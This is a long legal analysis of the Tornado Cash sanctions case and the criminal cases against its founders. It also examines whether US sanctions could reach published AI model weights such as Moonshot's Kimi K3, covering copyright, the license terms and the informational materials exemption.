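A 2026 Texas case shows that the ruling may be of little help to a developer who wants certainty in advance. Michael Lewellen had written Pharos, an Ethereum crowdfunding tool that he described as neutral software with no custody of users' money. He asked a federal court to declare that it did not make him a money transmitter, a kind of business that US law regulates. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case on 26 March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Federal Court Dismisses Crypto Developer's Pre-Enforcement Challenge Relating to His Crowdfunding Tool* (2026). A finding that code is not property under IEEPA would not have answered Lewellen's question, because the laws on money transmission apply to what a person or business does. His position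 also differed from that of the Tornado Cash users, whom OFAC had already forbidden to use the software.

The Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, concerned a different word in the same statute. The justices had to decide whether the power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. Imported goods are property under any definition, so the Court had no reason to decide whether property must be something a person can own. The decision also left the president's power to block property intact.

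*Learning Resources* helps opponents of the Tornado Cash sanctions in a more general way, by making it harder for the government to argue that courts should stretch IEEPA's wording because the president has declared an emergency. But another appeals court could refuse to stretch the wording and still disagree with Willett, if it concluded that the ordinary meaning of "property" includes a valuable program that nobody controls.

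## The 2025 delisting and the prosecution of the developers

The sanctions on Tornado Cash stayed in force for almost four months after the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024. The users asked Judge Pitman to enter a final judgment that would force OFAC to lift them. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the Treasury proposed two alternatives on 18 March 2025. Pitman could limit the judgment to the immutable contracts and send the rest back to OFAC, or he could pause the case while OFAC delisted Tornado Cash. The Treasury also argued that voiding the whole designation would harm national security.

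OFAC delisted Tornado Cash three days later, before Pitman had chosen. The Treasury attributed the decision to "novel legal and policy issues" in using financial sanctions where technology and law are still changing. It said it had "exercised [its] discretion", not that the Fifth Circuit had required the delisting. A later official can more easily restore a listing that OFAC dropped as a matter of policy than one it dropped because the law forbade it.

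On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) informed Pitman that the case was moot because the users already had what they wanted, leaving him nothing to decide. The users replied that OFAC could not escape a judgment by suspending the conduct they had sued over. Coinbase had financed their lawsuit, and its chief lawyer, Paul Grewal, similarly complained that the Treasury had given no assurance that it would not list Tornado Cash again.

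Pitman ruled for the users on 28 April 2025. He declared the designation of Tornado Cash unlawful, set it aside, and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes his finding that the Treasury had not ruled out reenacting "precisely the same" designation.

Pitman's judgment voided the entire listing, including the contracts that TORN voters could change. The Treasury had also wanted him to treat the ruling as narrow, but he declined to say how broadly future courts should read it.

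In Coin Center's Florida appeal, both sides asked the court to close the case but disagreed about why it was moot. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to* (2025) quotes the joint motion, in which the government said the delisting made the case moot and Coin Center said it would be moot only once nobody could appeal the Texas judgment. The Treasury's sixty days to appeal ran out on 27 June, and the Eleventh Circuit closed the case the following week. By then both conditions had been met, so the court did not have to decide which one made the case moot.

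### What a new designation could cover

The injunction quoted by Bitcoinist bars the Treasury from enforcing the designation that the users challenged, but OFAC could still issue a different one. Bitcoinist's report that the Treasury is barred from reinstating the sanctions is therefore too broad.

OFAC would almost certainly lose if it listed the immutable pools again on the old theory. Other circuits can reject the Fifth Circuit's view of property, but federal law lets people sue the government where they live, so a single affected user in Texas could bring the case in a court bound by the ruling.

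OFAC would have a better chance if it listed the DAO as an entity and blocked only what the DAO controls, such as the relayer registry and the governance contract. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *A Whirlwind of Change*, note that in its March filing the Treasury stressed the difference between contracts that people can change and those they cannot, and pointed out that the appeals court had not ruled on whether Tornado Cash is an entity. They read the delisting as an attempt to preserve OFAC's freedom of action. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following The Fifth Circuit's Decision* (2025) concludes that the delisting may leave OFAC able to make similar designations.

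Such a listing could have much of the effect of the first one. If Americans could not lawfully use the website or a relayer, they would have to send transactions directly to the pools. That would be legal, but few of them know how to do it.

Courts might reject the entity theory, though. At the Fifth Circuit hearing, Judge Edith Jones called the sanctions "a solution in search of an entity" and asked whether the people in the courtroom would be "a Rolex entity" if they all wore Rolex watches. Her comparison works against a definition that covers every TORN holder, but less well against one limited to active members.

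The DeFi Education Fund argues that no entity exists because the software would keep running if the developers and the DAO disappeared. OFAC could not stop the pools by listing the DAO, which is a good reason to doubt that the listing would achieve much. But there could still be an entity to list, just as a bankrupt publisher was still a company even though its books stay in circulation.

### The charges against Roman Storm

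The delisting did not help Tornado Cash's developers. Federal agents had arrested Roman Storm, one of the three founders, in Washington State in August 2023, and prosecutors in New York had charged him and Roman Semenov with three counts of conspiracy. The verdict form of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) lists the same three counts.

| Conspiracy to | Maximum sentence | Jury's decision, August 2025 | Conduct alleged |
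|---|---|---|---|
| Launder money | 20 years | No verdict | Helping criminals hide more than $1 billion |
| Operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | 5 years | Guilty | Running a service that moved money the founders knew came from crime |
| Violate IEEPA | 20 years | No verdict | Helping the Lazarus Group move money out of a listed wallet |

Prosecutors relied on Storm's control over the parts around the pools, so they did not have to show that he could open or close a pool. The IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023) summarizes the allegations that the founders created the service's core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service, and made millions of dollars from it. The pools charged no fee, but the founders held TORN tokens.

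The evidence of what Storm knew was at least as important. Theft victims wrote to the founders asking for help, and according to the indictment the founders refused to add any controls. In April 2022, after the Lazarus Group had begun sending stolen Ether through the pools, they did add a sanctions check to the website. Prosecutors alleged that the founders did this so they could announce they were complying, while agreeing in private chats that it would not work. A thief could get around the check by moving the money to a new address first.

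The sanctions charge does not depend on the listing of Tornado Cash. The alleged transfers took place in April and May 2022, about three months before OFAC listed the software, and involved a wallet that OFAC had already identified as belonging to Lazarus. The stolen Ether in that wallet was property under any definition. So neither the Fifth Circuit's ruling nor the delisting defeats the charge, although prosecutors must still prove that Storm acted willfully.

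The name of the charge on which the jury convicted Storm is misleading. The statute covers businesses that lack a state license or federal registration, but also those that transmit money they know to be the proceeds of crime. In May 2025, two months before the trial, prosecutors dropped the allegation about registration and kept the one about criminal proceeds, so a license would not have protected him.

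Storm's lawyers argued that a person cannot transmit money he never controls. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this argument in September 2024, when she refused to dismiss the case, and held that the statute does not require control over the funds. Control was decisive in the Fifth Circuit because the judges there were considering whether the pools could be anyone's property, whereas Failla was considering whether Storm had taken part in a business that moved other people's money.

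Her reading makes it hard to say where the business ends, because it does not require control. Running a relayer looks more like transmitting money than writing the pool's code does. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) cites court documents as showing that Chainalysis itself ran a relayer in 2022 to earn fees. Storm complained that a company that helped the prosecution trace the transactions had profited from the same service. The example shows how many people could fall within a definition that ignores control, though it does not answer the evidence that Storm knew about particular thefts.

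### Storm's motion for acquittal and the retrial

In September 2025, Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three counts, saying the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard argument in April 2026. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reported that she signaled she might not decide soon. The motion was still undecided on 25 August, when she postponed the retrial on the two deadlocked counts to 26 April 2027. Prosecutors had wanted it to start in October 2026. Storm faces up to 40 years on the deadlocked counts, and Failla has not yet sentenced him on the third.

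If Failla grants the motion and acquits Storm on the deadlocked counts, prosecutors cannot appeal, because a second trial would violate the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offense. If she overturns the conviction, they can appeal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

In 2026, the Supreme Court held that the internet provider Cox was not liable for supplying a service that some customers used to pirate music. Storm's lawyers told Failla that the ruling might bear on his case. The comparison is stronger for the ordinary running of Tornado Cash, which also had lawful users, than for the weeks after the founders learned about the Lazarus wallet. Cox was also a civil copyright case, so the Court did not directly interpret any of the statutes under which Storm was charged.

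The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found that the venue was proper and that the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was reliable enough. Neither finding bears much on the case against Storm, who never hid his role. Bitcoin Fog also took custody of its customers' coins, so Sterlingov had the kind of control that Storm says he lacked.

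### Roman Semenov's personal listing

Semenov, a Russian citizen, was still at large when prosecutors unsealed the indictment, and OFAC put him on the SDN list the same day. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Roman Semenov, Co-Founder of Sanctioned Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2023) describes his conduct much as the indictment does. According to Treasury, he promoted the mixer, advised users on how to stay anonymous, and kept paying for infrastructure after he learned that Lazarus was using it.

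The Treasury's release acknowledged that the founders had added a screening tool, but said they knew it would be easy to evade. The DeFi Education Fund misstates the release when it writes that OFAC recognized that Semenov had taken "the proper precautions" to screen out the North Korean wallet.

OFAC originally listed Semenov under both the cyber order and the North Korea order. In March 2025 it removed the cyber listing and kept the North Korea one. One of the grounds for the cyber listing was that he had supported Tornado Cash, which made little sense once Tornado Cash was off the list. The ground for the North Korea listing was that he had supported the North Korean government, which does not depend on the software's legal status. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still showed him under the North Korea program in December 2025, with eight Ethereum addresses under his name.

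The cases of Storm and Semenov show that the government can sanction a developer much more easily than it can convict one. After weeks of evidence, a jury could not agree on whether Storm had conspired to violate sanctions. OFAC listed Semenov for closely related conduct without a trial, and he must petition OFAC or sue to be removed.

The listing also slightly restricts work on the software. Americans may again use Tornado Cash, but they may not pay Semenov or accept services from him. An American who arranged for him to fix a fault in the website, even for free, could break the law, though someone else could lawfully make the same repair.

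### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

The third founder, Alexey Pertsev, lived in the Netherlands, where a court convicted him of money laundering on 14 May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* puts the amount laundered through the tool at more than $2 billion, while Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* gives the indictment's figure as $1.2 billion.

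Pertsev argued that Tornado Cash ran by itself and that its users were responsible for what they did with it. The judges answered that it worked that way because he and his co-founders had built it to, and that the founders could have included a way to act against abuse if they had wanted one. On this view, the founders had to answer for their inability to intervene in 2022 because it resulted from their own earlier choices.

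Under Dutch law, a person can act intentionally by knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result, so the court did not need to find that Pertsev wanted criminals to use the mixer or had agreed with any of them. The judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the Ether going into the pools came from crime. This is easier to prove than the agreements alleged against Storm, which may partly explain why the Dutch judges convicted Pertsev of laundering when the New York jury could not decide.

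The two courts' views of immutability are compatible because they concern different times and different questions. The Fifth Circuit focused on the result of giving up control, that the pools had no owner in 2022, while the Dutch court focused on the decision to build a mixer that nobody could police. By giving up control, a developer can therefore put software beyond the reach of sanctions but also supply evidence for a prosecution.

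The Dutch reasoning is partly persuasive. Railgun later showed that a privacy tool can check deposits against blacklists without taking custody of anyone's money, so the founders had options besides having no controls or running an ordinary custodial business. But such checks miss stolen money until someone blacklists it. Keeping a power to intervene is also risky, because the operator of the early pools could have emptied them.

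It is harder to decide how long a developer should be held responsible for a choice. A person who publishes a program and never touches it again has made the same choice as the founders, and if that choice were enough for liability, the person could become liable for crimes strangers commit years later. Pertsev's case does not settle this, because he kept developing Tornado Cash until his arrest in August 2022. The judges could point to three years of work, and public reports had linked the mixer to thefts during much of that time.

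Pertsev appealed within days of the verdict. Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal* reports that a Dutch court let him leave prison in February 2025 to prepare his case. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* describes a preliminary hearing at which his lawyers challenged the prosecution's evidence and asked for insight into Chainalysis's tracing software. If the tracing proved unreliable, the estimate of the amount laundered might fall, but the finding that he accepted the risk of laundering could stand.

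Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, has a broader objection. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* quotes her as saying at a 2026 conference, while the appeal was pending, that the main question is whether a software developer can be held criminally liable. The appeals court could answer yes and still acquit him, for example by requiring proof that he knew about particular criminal deposits.

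### Justice Department policy and the bills in Congress

The US Justice Department has moved toward the developers' position since Storm's arrest, but not far enough to end his case. On 7 April 2025, Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, issued the memorandum *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. He told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges, mixers and wallet providers for their users' actions or for unwitting regulatory violations. He also disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, which had helped bring the charges against Storm and Semenov. Prosecutors in New York reviewed the Storm case under the new policy, dropped the registration allegation, and took the rest to trial.

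On 21 August 2025, about two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He also said the department would not approve new charges of transmitting criminal proceeds over software that is truly decentralized and only automates transactions between users, if the developer has no custody or control of the users' assets.

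That description fits the main Tornado Cash pools quite well, and the jury had just convicted Storm on the same charge. But Galeotti was talking about new charges, and he left prosecutors free to bring laundering and sanctions cases against developers who intend to help criminals. The department later chose to retry Storm on those two charges. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that superiors at the department have scrutinized the case, so support for it in Washington may not be firm.

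Other developers benefited little from the change. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York sentenced the two founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin privacy tool that left users in control of their coins, one to five years in prison and the other to four. Both had pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal proceeds. They had run a central server that coordinated the mixing, a more active role than publishing code.

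A defendant cannot enforce a department policy in court, and the next attorney general can withdraw it, so developers have asked Congress for a statute. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134. Under the bill, developers who do not control users' funds would not count as money transmitters. A narrower bipartisan bill followed in February 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. It would limit the criminal statute itself to people who control other people's money. Neither bill had become law when Failla heard Storm's motion that April.

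Either bill would replace Failla's reading of the money transmission law with a test of whether the developer controls users' money, which would bring that law closer to the Fifth Circuit's approach to property. It would also make it much clearer whether the law covers a programmer who publishes a tool but never holds its users' money, a question Michael Lewellen failed to get the Texas court to answer.

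Neither bill, as described, deals with the charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate IEEPA, each of which carries a maximum sentence four times that of the money transmitting charge. Those charges depend on what the developer knew, agreed to and did. A developer who learns that a listed group is using the software and keeps paying for the software's website could still face both.

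## Whether published model weights are sanctionable property

The Fifth Circuit ruled that OFAC could not sanction the Tornado Cash pools, each a single program that nobody can stop, because nobody could own them. That reasoning does not cover a copy of published model weights, because everyone who downloads the weights gets a separate copy, which they can delete, change, sell or refuse to share. To block the copies of a Chinese model that Americans hold, OFAC would have to show that the Chinese developer still has an interest in them, and the Fifth Circuit did not rule on the interest requirement.

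No court has applied IEEPA to model weights. OFAC's regulations are fairly clear about dealing with a listed developer, but conclusions about copies that other people hold are mostly inference.

### The person and the property

On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

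Moonshot is a company, so unlike Tornado Cash, it easily counts as a person under OFAC's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022). These regulations implement the cyber order, which OFAC might use against a developer it accused of taking American technology.

The property element is harder, because "the weights" can mean a particular copy or the set of numbers that all the copies share. A university that downloads K3 can keep other people away from the copy on its server, erase it or give it to someone else. The university therefore has the control and the right to exclude that Willett required, so its copy is very likely property.

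Once model weights are public, nobody, including Moonshot, can recall them or physically stop others from running them. In this respect they resemble Tornado Cash's immutable pools. Published weights can be property only if the law gives somebody a right over them, such as a copyright. Copyrights count as property, so a copyright in the weights would let OFAC meet the property requirement, on which it lost the Tornado Cash case.

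OFAC would still have to connect that copyright to the copy on the university's server. A farmer who buys a patented pump owns the pump, although the inventor owns the patent. If OFAC sanctioned the inventor, the farmer could not buy a license to build more pumps, but few people would expect the farmer to stop using the original pump.

OFAC could reply that its regulations define an interest very broadly. It applied that definition when it treated the "dust" sent to celebrities in 2022 as blocked, and it might likewise argue that Moonshot keeps an interest in every copy of K3. The Fifth Circuit never ruled on that reading, though, and a court that follows *Loper Bright* may give it little weight.

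### Copyright in the weights

US law has not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and most of the legal writing is skeptical. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes weights as unlikely to qualify. As of mid-2026, the firm knew of no US decision that squarely established such a copyright. It also thinks nobody can patent bare numbers, though a developer may be able to patent a system or method that uses them.

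*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) sets out a detailed case against copyright in model weights. US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but the training process sets the individual weights. The Copyright Office has compared a person prompting an AI system to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer who trains a model may be in the same position. Copyright law also excludes systems and methods of operation, and they consider weights functional in this sense.

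Courts protect object code even though it is only ones and zeros, so one could argue that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. That answers the analogy well, but it doesn't show that a developer's choices can never amount to authorship. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats whether they can as an open question.

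The same paper suggests that weights may be a compressed copy of the training data, or a work derived from it. This theory would not help OFAC much, because most of the copyrights in the data belong to the people who wrote it. They would have the interest in K3, rather than Moonshot.

Moonshot could instead claim a copyright in its selection of the data, as the editor of an anthology can. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available online is creative enough to qualify, and the United States has no separate database right. They also think a model will rarely resemble its dataset closely enough to count as a derivative work.

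A court might not need to decide whether weights alone are property, because a release usually contains more than weights. Moonshot AI's license for K3 also covers configuration files, documentation, and code for training and running the model. That code can be copyrighted if people wrote it. The K3 page on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts models, includes instructions for users of one popular software library to let it run code from Moonshot's repository. OFAC could therefore point to a copyright in part of the package. A cautious user might avoid this problem by running the weights with independently written software.

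If a court did recognize a copyright in the weights, OFAC could argue that everyone who runs K3 is using Moonshot's property with Moonshot's permission. Running a model requires loading it into memory, which can count as copying it. Users could reply that US copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program load it in order to use it, but they would have to persuade the court that weights are a program and that a person who downloads them owns the copy.

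Stronger copyright in model weights would help Moonshot in an ordinary lawsuit against a competitor, but it would put Moonshot's American users at greater risk if OFAC sanctioned the company. American developers that want courts to protect their own weights would also strengthen the argument that Moonshot's weights are property OFAC can block, because copyright law treats foreign and American owners alike.

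### License terms, the name and the official page

The K3 license gives anyone permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model. It then sets two commercial conditions.

The first condition applies to companies that sell "model as a service", which roughly means giving customers direct access to a model. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The second condition requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

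A cloud platform that earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, needs an agreement but does not have to display the name. A retailer with billions in sales can put K3 in its shopping assistant without an agreement, as long as neither it nor an affiliate sells access to models.

The requirement of a separate agreement is probably OFAC's best evidence that Moonshot keeps an interest in the published model. OFAC defines property to include future and contingent interests, and Moonshot presumably wants these agreements so it can charge for them, although the license does not mention a fee. Judge Pitman found an interest in Tornado Cash's relayer fees, and a hosting fee would be more closely connected to K3 because the platform would be paying to use the weights themselves.

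This evidence is much weaker for the university's copy, because the license gives Moonshot no right to payment for internal use, however much the university runs the model. If Iraq's possible claim to an American supplier's money was too remote in 1992, Moonshot's hope of charging somebody else is surely too remote to give it an interest in the university's file.

Moonshot may also have trouble enforcing the license. Open-source licenses are essentially copyright licenses, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. If nobody holds a copyright in the weights, Moonshot has given people permission to do something they could already do. It would have to rely on contract law, and a person who copied K3 from a colleague's hard drive may never have agreed to a contract.

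Henderson and Lemley explain that even with a valid copyright, an owner can sue for infringement only over limits tied directly to the copyright permission. Other promises are enforceable, if at all, as contract terms. They also describe how Meta sent copyright takedown notices in 2023 to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, then gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices.

OFAC's definition of property also lists trademarks, so sanctions would block any rights Moonshot has in the name "Kimi K3". But those rights do not cover the weights, and a company can rename its copy without changing the model.

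The display condition could still cause trouble for a company with a large product. Removing the name would break the license, but keeping it would advertise a listed firm, and OFAC's examples of services that Americans may not provide to a listed person include public relations. A line of text on a screen probably is not a public relations service, but a careful lawyer might not want to rely on that.

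Moonshot no longer has a trade-secret interest in K3's published weights. Trade-secret protection lasts only while the owner keeps the information confidential, as Chambers explains. According to the technology blog Interconnected, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own platform from 16 July until the company released the weights on 27 July, so the weights could have been a trade secret for those eleven days. Moonshot may still have trade secrets in its unpublished training data and methods, but a person who downloads K3 does not receive those.

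Moonshot still controls its official Hugging Face page, where it can replace the files, take them down or offer them to future users on different terms. Willett accepted that people can own smart contracts that their developers can disconnect, and by that reasoning Moonshot has an interest in the account and the files stored there. It has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

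### What Americans could do if OFAC listed Moonshot

The Treasury secretary warned Chinese companies of possible sanctions after a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, CTech reported. If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN list under the cyber order, an American without an OFAC license would be in roughly the following position.

| Act | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
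| Paying for Moonshot's hosted service | Forbidden | OFAC's regulations |
| Hosting Moonshot's official page | Forbidden as a service to Moonshot; keeping the files up without its involvement is arguable | OFAC's regulations for the service; inference for the files |
| Downloading from the official page | Arguable | The regulations forbid receiving goods or services, but the informational materials exemption may apply |
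| Downloading a third party's copy | Arguable, probably free | Inference |
| Running a copy already held | Probably free | Inference |
| Selling a fine-tuned version | Arguable for most sellers; signing the agreement that large platforms need is forbidden | OFAC's regulations for the agreement; inference for the rest |
| Sending Moonshot bug fixes | Forbidden if it means working for or with Moonshot | OFAC's regulations, applied by inference to unpaid fixes |

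Sanctions on Moonshot would clearly cover its hosted service, whether or not model weights are property, because using the service involves dealing with Moonshot directly. Even a free account would be prohibited, as would access through an American reseller that passed requests on to Moonshot's computers.

If Moonshot were sanctioned, Hugging Face could not keep providing it an account, for the same reason that GitHub had grounds to close the Tornado Cash account. What Hugging Face should do with the weight files is less clear. If they are Moonshot's property, the rules call for freezing them rather than deleting them. Hugging Face could keep them up as read-only files, as GitHub eventually did with the Tornado Cash code. But GitHub's choice reflects only one careful company's view of what was allowed, and OFAC's guidance at the time concerned source code rather than weights.

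If the page stayed up, or Moonshot offered the file from a server in China, the ban on receiving goods or services from a listed person could cover even a free download.

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) takes a more permissive view of code. In the foundation's interpretation, OFAC generally treats open-source code as informational material. On this reading, an American may accept existing code from a listed person but may not ask for new code or changes. The foundation acknowledges that OFAC has not issued clear guidance on open source, and its advice does not mention model weights. If the exemption for informational material does not cover weights, downloading K3 from Moonshot is probably forbidden.

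Downloading a third party's copy avoids most of this difficulty. If a university in Canada posts K3 for its own reasons, an American who downloads it receives nothing directly from Moonshot and provides nothing to it. The answer would change if the university were acting at Moonshot's direction, because OFAC's rules on services cover work that others do on a listed person's instructions.

The remaining risk comes from copyright. The K3 license grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy, so a person who first downloads the model after the listing may be receiving a new right from Moonshot. OFAC defines a transfer to include creating a right in property, and a transfer of blocked property without OFAC's authorization is void. The downloader could try to rely on a sublicense from the university instead, since the K3 license lets each holder grant sublicenses. This problem does not arise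 if nobody holds a copyright in K3.

Someone who already has K3 is in a better position, because the download was lawful at the time and running the model requires no contact with Moonshot. OFAC's regulations recognize rights in blocked property acquired before a listing only if, by then, the person holding the property had written notice of the transfer or had acknowledged it in writing. A user who saved the license along with the weights seems to satisfy this rule, if it applies at all.

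But a license granted before sanctions does not permit new dealings that the sanctions forbid, because the regulations apply "notwithstanding any contract entered into or any license or permit granted" earlier. If OFAC convinced a court that Moonshot still had an interest in every copy, each American holder would have to stop using the model and report it to OFAC. Thousands of people would file reports about the same file, and Moonshot would still have its own copies. These consequences make the broad reading unattractive, though still legally possible.

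### Selling K3 and fixing its bugs

A small company can adapt K3 to review legal documents and sell the result without contacting or paying Moonshot. Its legal argument is much the same as the university's, although the sale gives OFAC a more conventional transaction to challenge. Sanctions on Moonshot would not restrict the sale if Moonshot has no interest in the weights, but if it does, the company would be selling something that contains blocked property.

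For cloud platforms, the license matters even if weights are not Moonshot's property. A platform above the $20 million threshold needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and OFAC's regulations forbid Americans to negotiate with a listed company or enter into contracts it has signed. A platform that already had an agreement could not keep paying under it. According to Interconnected, almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed the threshold. Listing Moonshot could therefore remove K3 from most American platforms even if OFAC did not block downloaded copies.

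A bold platform might keep selling K3 without an agreement, on the theory that Moonshot has no copyright to enforce. Moonshot could sue it in the United States, because OFAC's rules generally allow American lawyers to bring cases for listed clients. Moonshot could not use a judgment to obtain blocked property without an OFAC license, so the platform would face little immediate risk of having to pay, but Moonshot could collect once OFAC lifted the sanctions. Most large platforms would probably drop the model rather than defend selling a sanctioned company's product in breach of the model's license.

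Bug fixes raise a different issue because they are work rather than property, and the ban on services to a listed person doesn't exempt volunteers. The Linux Foundation warns that discussing a proposed change with a listed company's developer, or helping to improve that change, could count as a service. An American who fixes a bug at Moonshot's request, or works on the fix with its engineers, would clearly be taking that risk.

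Posting the same repair publicly, for every holder of K3 to use, is easier to defend. Moonshot could benefit, but so could anyone else, and the programmer would not be working with the company. This is an inference, and OFAC did not answer a very similar question, whether people could develop the Tornado Cash code further.

Linux developers have already had to make such distinctions. In October 2024, the project excluded several Russian maintainers, who review and manage changes to parts of the software, because of US sanctions. The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025) reports that one of them returned once it was established that he no longer worked for a sanctioned company. Leaving that company changed whom his work might benefit, not his skills as a programmer.

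Programmers outside the United States are not bound in the same way, but OFAC could list them for giving Moonshot technological support. OFAC's definition of technology covers technical data and "other recorded instructions", which could well include a software patch.

### Permissive licenses and anonymous releases

The cloud platforms' problem depends on the K3 license, which did not apply to Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2. K2's license, Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), gives much the same broad permission but does not require a separate agreement. Its only addition to the standard MIT text, quoted by Willison, requires very large products to display the model's name. Some developers require even less. Alibaba's Qwen models mostly use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no payment terms, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance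 of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

If OFAC listed the developer of a model released on such terms, Americans still could not buy the developer's hosted service, run its official page or work for it. But a cloud platform could offer the model from its own computers without signing an agreement with the developer or paying it. OFAC could no longer point to a future hosting fee, so its claim that the developer has an interest in the model would rest mainly on an uncertain copyright in the weights and a more ordinary one in the accompanying code. This makes the platform's position much stronger, though that is again only an inference.

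Moonshot could not safely wait for a listing before giving K3's users the same freedom. OFAC's definition of a transfer also includes surrendering or releasing a right, so if Moonshot has rights in K3 that fall under US jurisdiction, it would need OFAC's permission to give them up after a listing. A developer that wants to protect its American users this way has to act before a listing, as the Tornado Cash developers did when they gave up control of the pools two years before OFAC acted.

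If somebody posts a powerful model anonymously and never returns, OFAC would have difficulty proving that a foreign person has an interest in the copies, because it would not know who made the model or where that person lives. The Fifth Circuit's ruling about unownable software would not protect the users, because every holder can still own a copy.

OFAC might try to list the account, as it first listed Tornado Cash without naming anyone. That could stop an American host from serving the account, but OFAC would still lack proof that other people's copies are sanctionable property.

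An author who publishes weights anonymously also does not give up copyright. If the author attached no license, the author keeps whatever rights exist, and users have no permission. If the government later identifies the author as a foreigner, that person could have a better claim to an interest in the weights than a company that had published them under a permissive license.

### American developers and American versions of foreign models

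IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and weights that an American company trains, owns and publishes have no obvious foreign owner. The cyber order now covers only foreign persons, so OFAC could not use it to list an American developer as it could Moonshot. Foreigners who download the model own their copies, but OFAC can freeze only property in the United States or held by a US person.

An American developer's weights could still be sanctionable if a foreign party has an interest in them, because courts have allowed the government to block an American charity's assets on the ground that Hamas had an interest in them. OFAC would have a comparable argument if the developer held its weights for a foreign company or owed that company a share of the revenue. It would not have that argument if the developer merely had ordinary foreign customers, unless a court accepted that anyone who benefits from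 a model has an interest in it.

A more likely complication would arise if an American company fine-tuned K3 and published the result. The company's changes are its own, but most of what the new model can do comes from the weights that Moonshot trained. If Moonshot has an interest in K3, OFAC could argue that the interest carries over to the American version, however many times others modify it. If Moonshot has no interest in K3, the American company can keep publishing and improving its model after a listing, provided it does not pay Moonshot or work with it.

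## The exemption for informational materials and the protection of speech

Even if Moonshot has an interest in every copy of K3, OFAC may not be able to stop Americans from downloading the model. IEEPA gives the president no power over trade in information, and the First Amendment forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. The government can still restrict speech if its reasons are good enough, but the IEEPA exemption has no such balancing test once a court finds that something is information. No court has decided whether either limit covers model weights.

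### What Congress exempted in 1988 and 1994

The informational materials exemption is also called the Berman Amendment, after Congressman Howard Berman. In the years before it passed, US officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for such material from Cuba. The government routinely defended these measures as side effects of a commercial embargo. Congress responded in 1988 by adding publications, films, posters, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials" to the short list of what the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" under IEEPA.

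Congress widened the exemption in 1994. It now covers the import and export of "any information or informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress also added CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the examples, and made clear that the list is not complete. According to the conference report on the 1994 law, no embargo may restrict the import or export of information that the First Amendment protects.

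The exemption does not cover some exports, mainly those that the United States controls for national security or to stop the spread of weapons. Imports have no matching exception. Export controls could therefore remove the exemption from weights that an American company sends abroad, but not from Chinese weights brought into the United States.

### Finished works and works made to order

OFAC applies the exemption only to works that are "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. Under its Iran rules, an American can import a finished Iranian film, but cannot pay the director an advance for the next one, help produce it, or provide marketing for it. (Prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines are allowed.)

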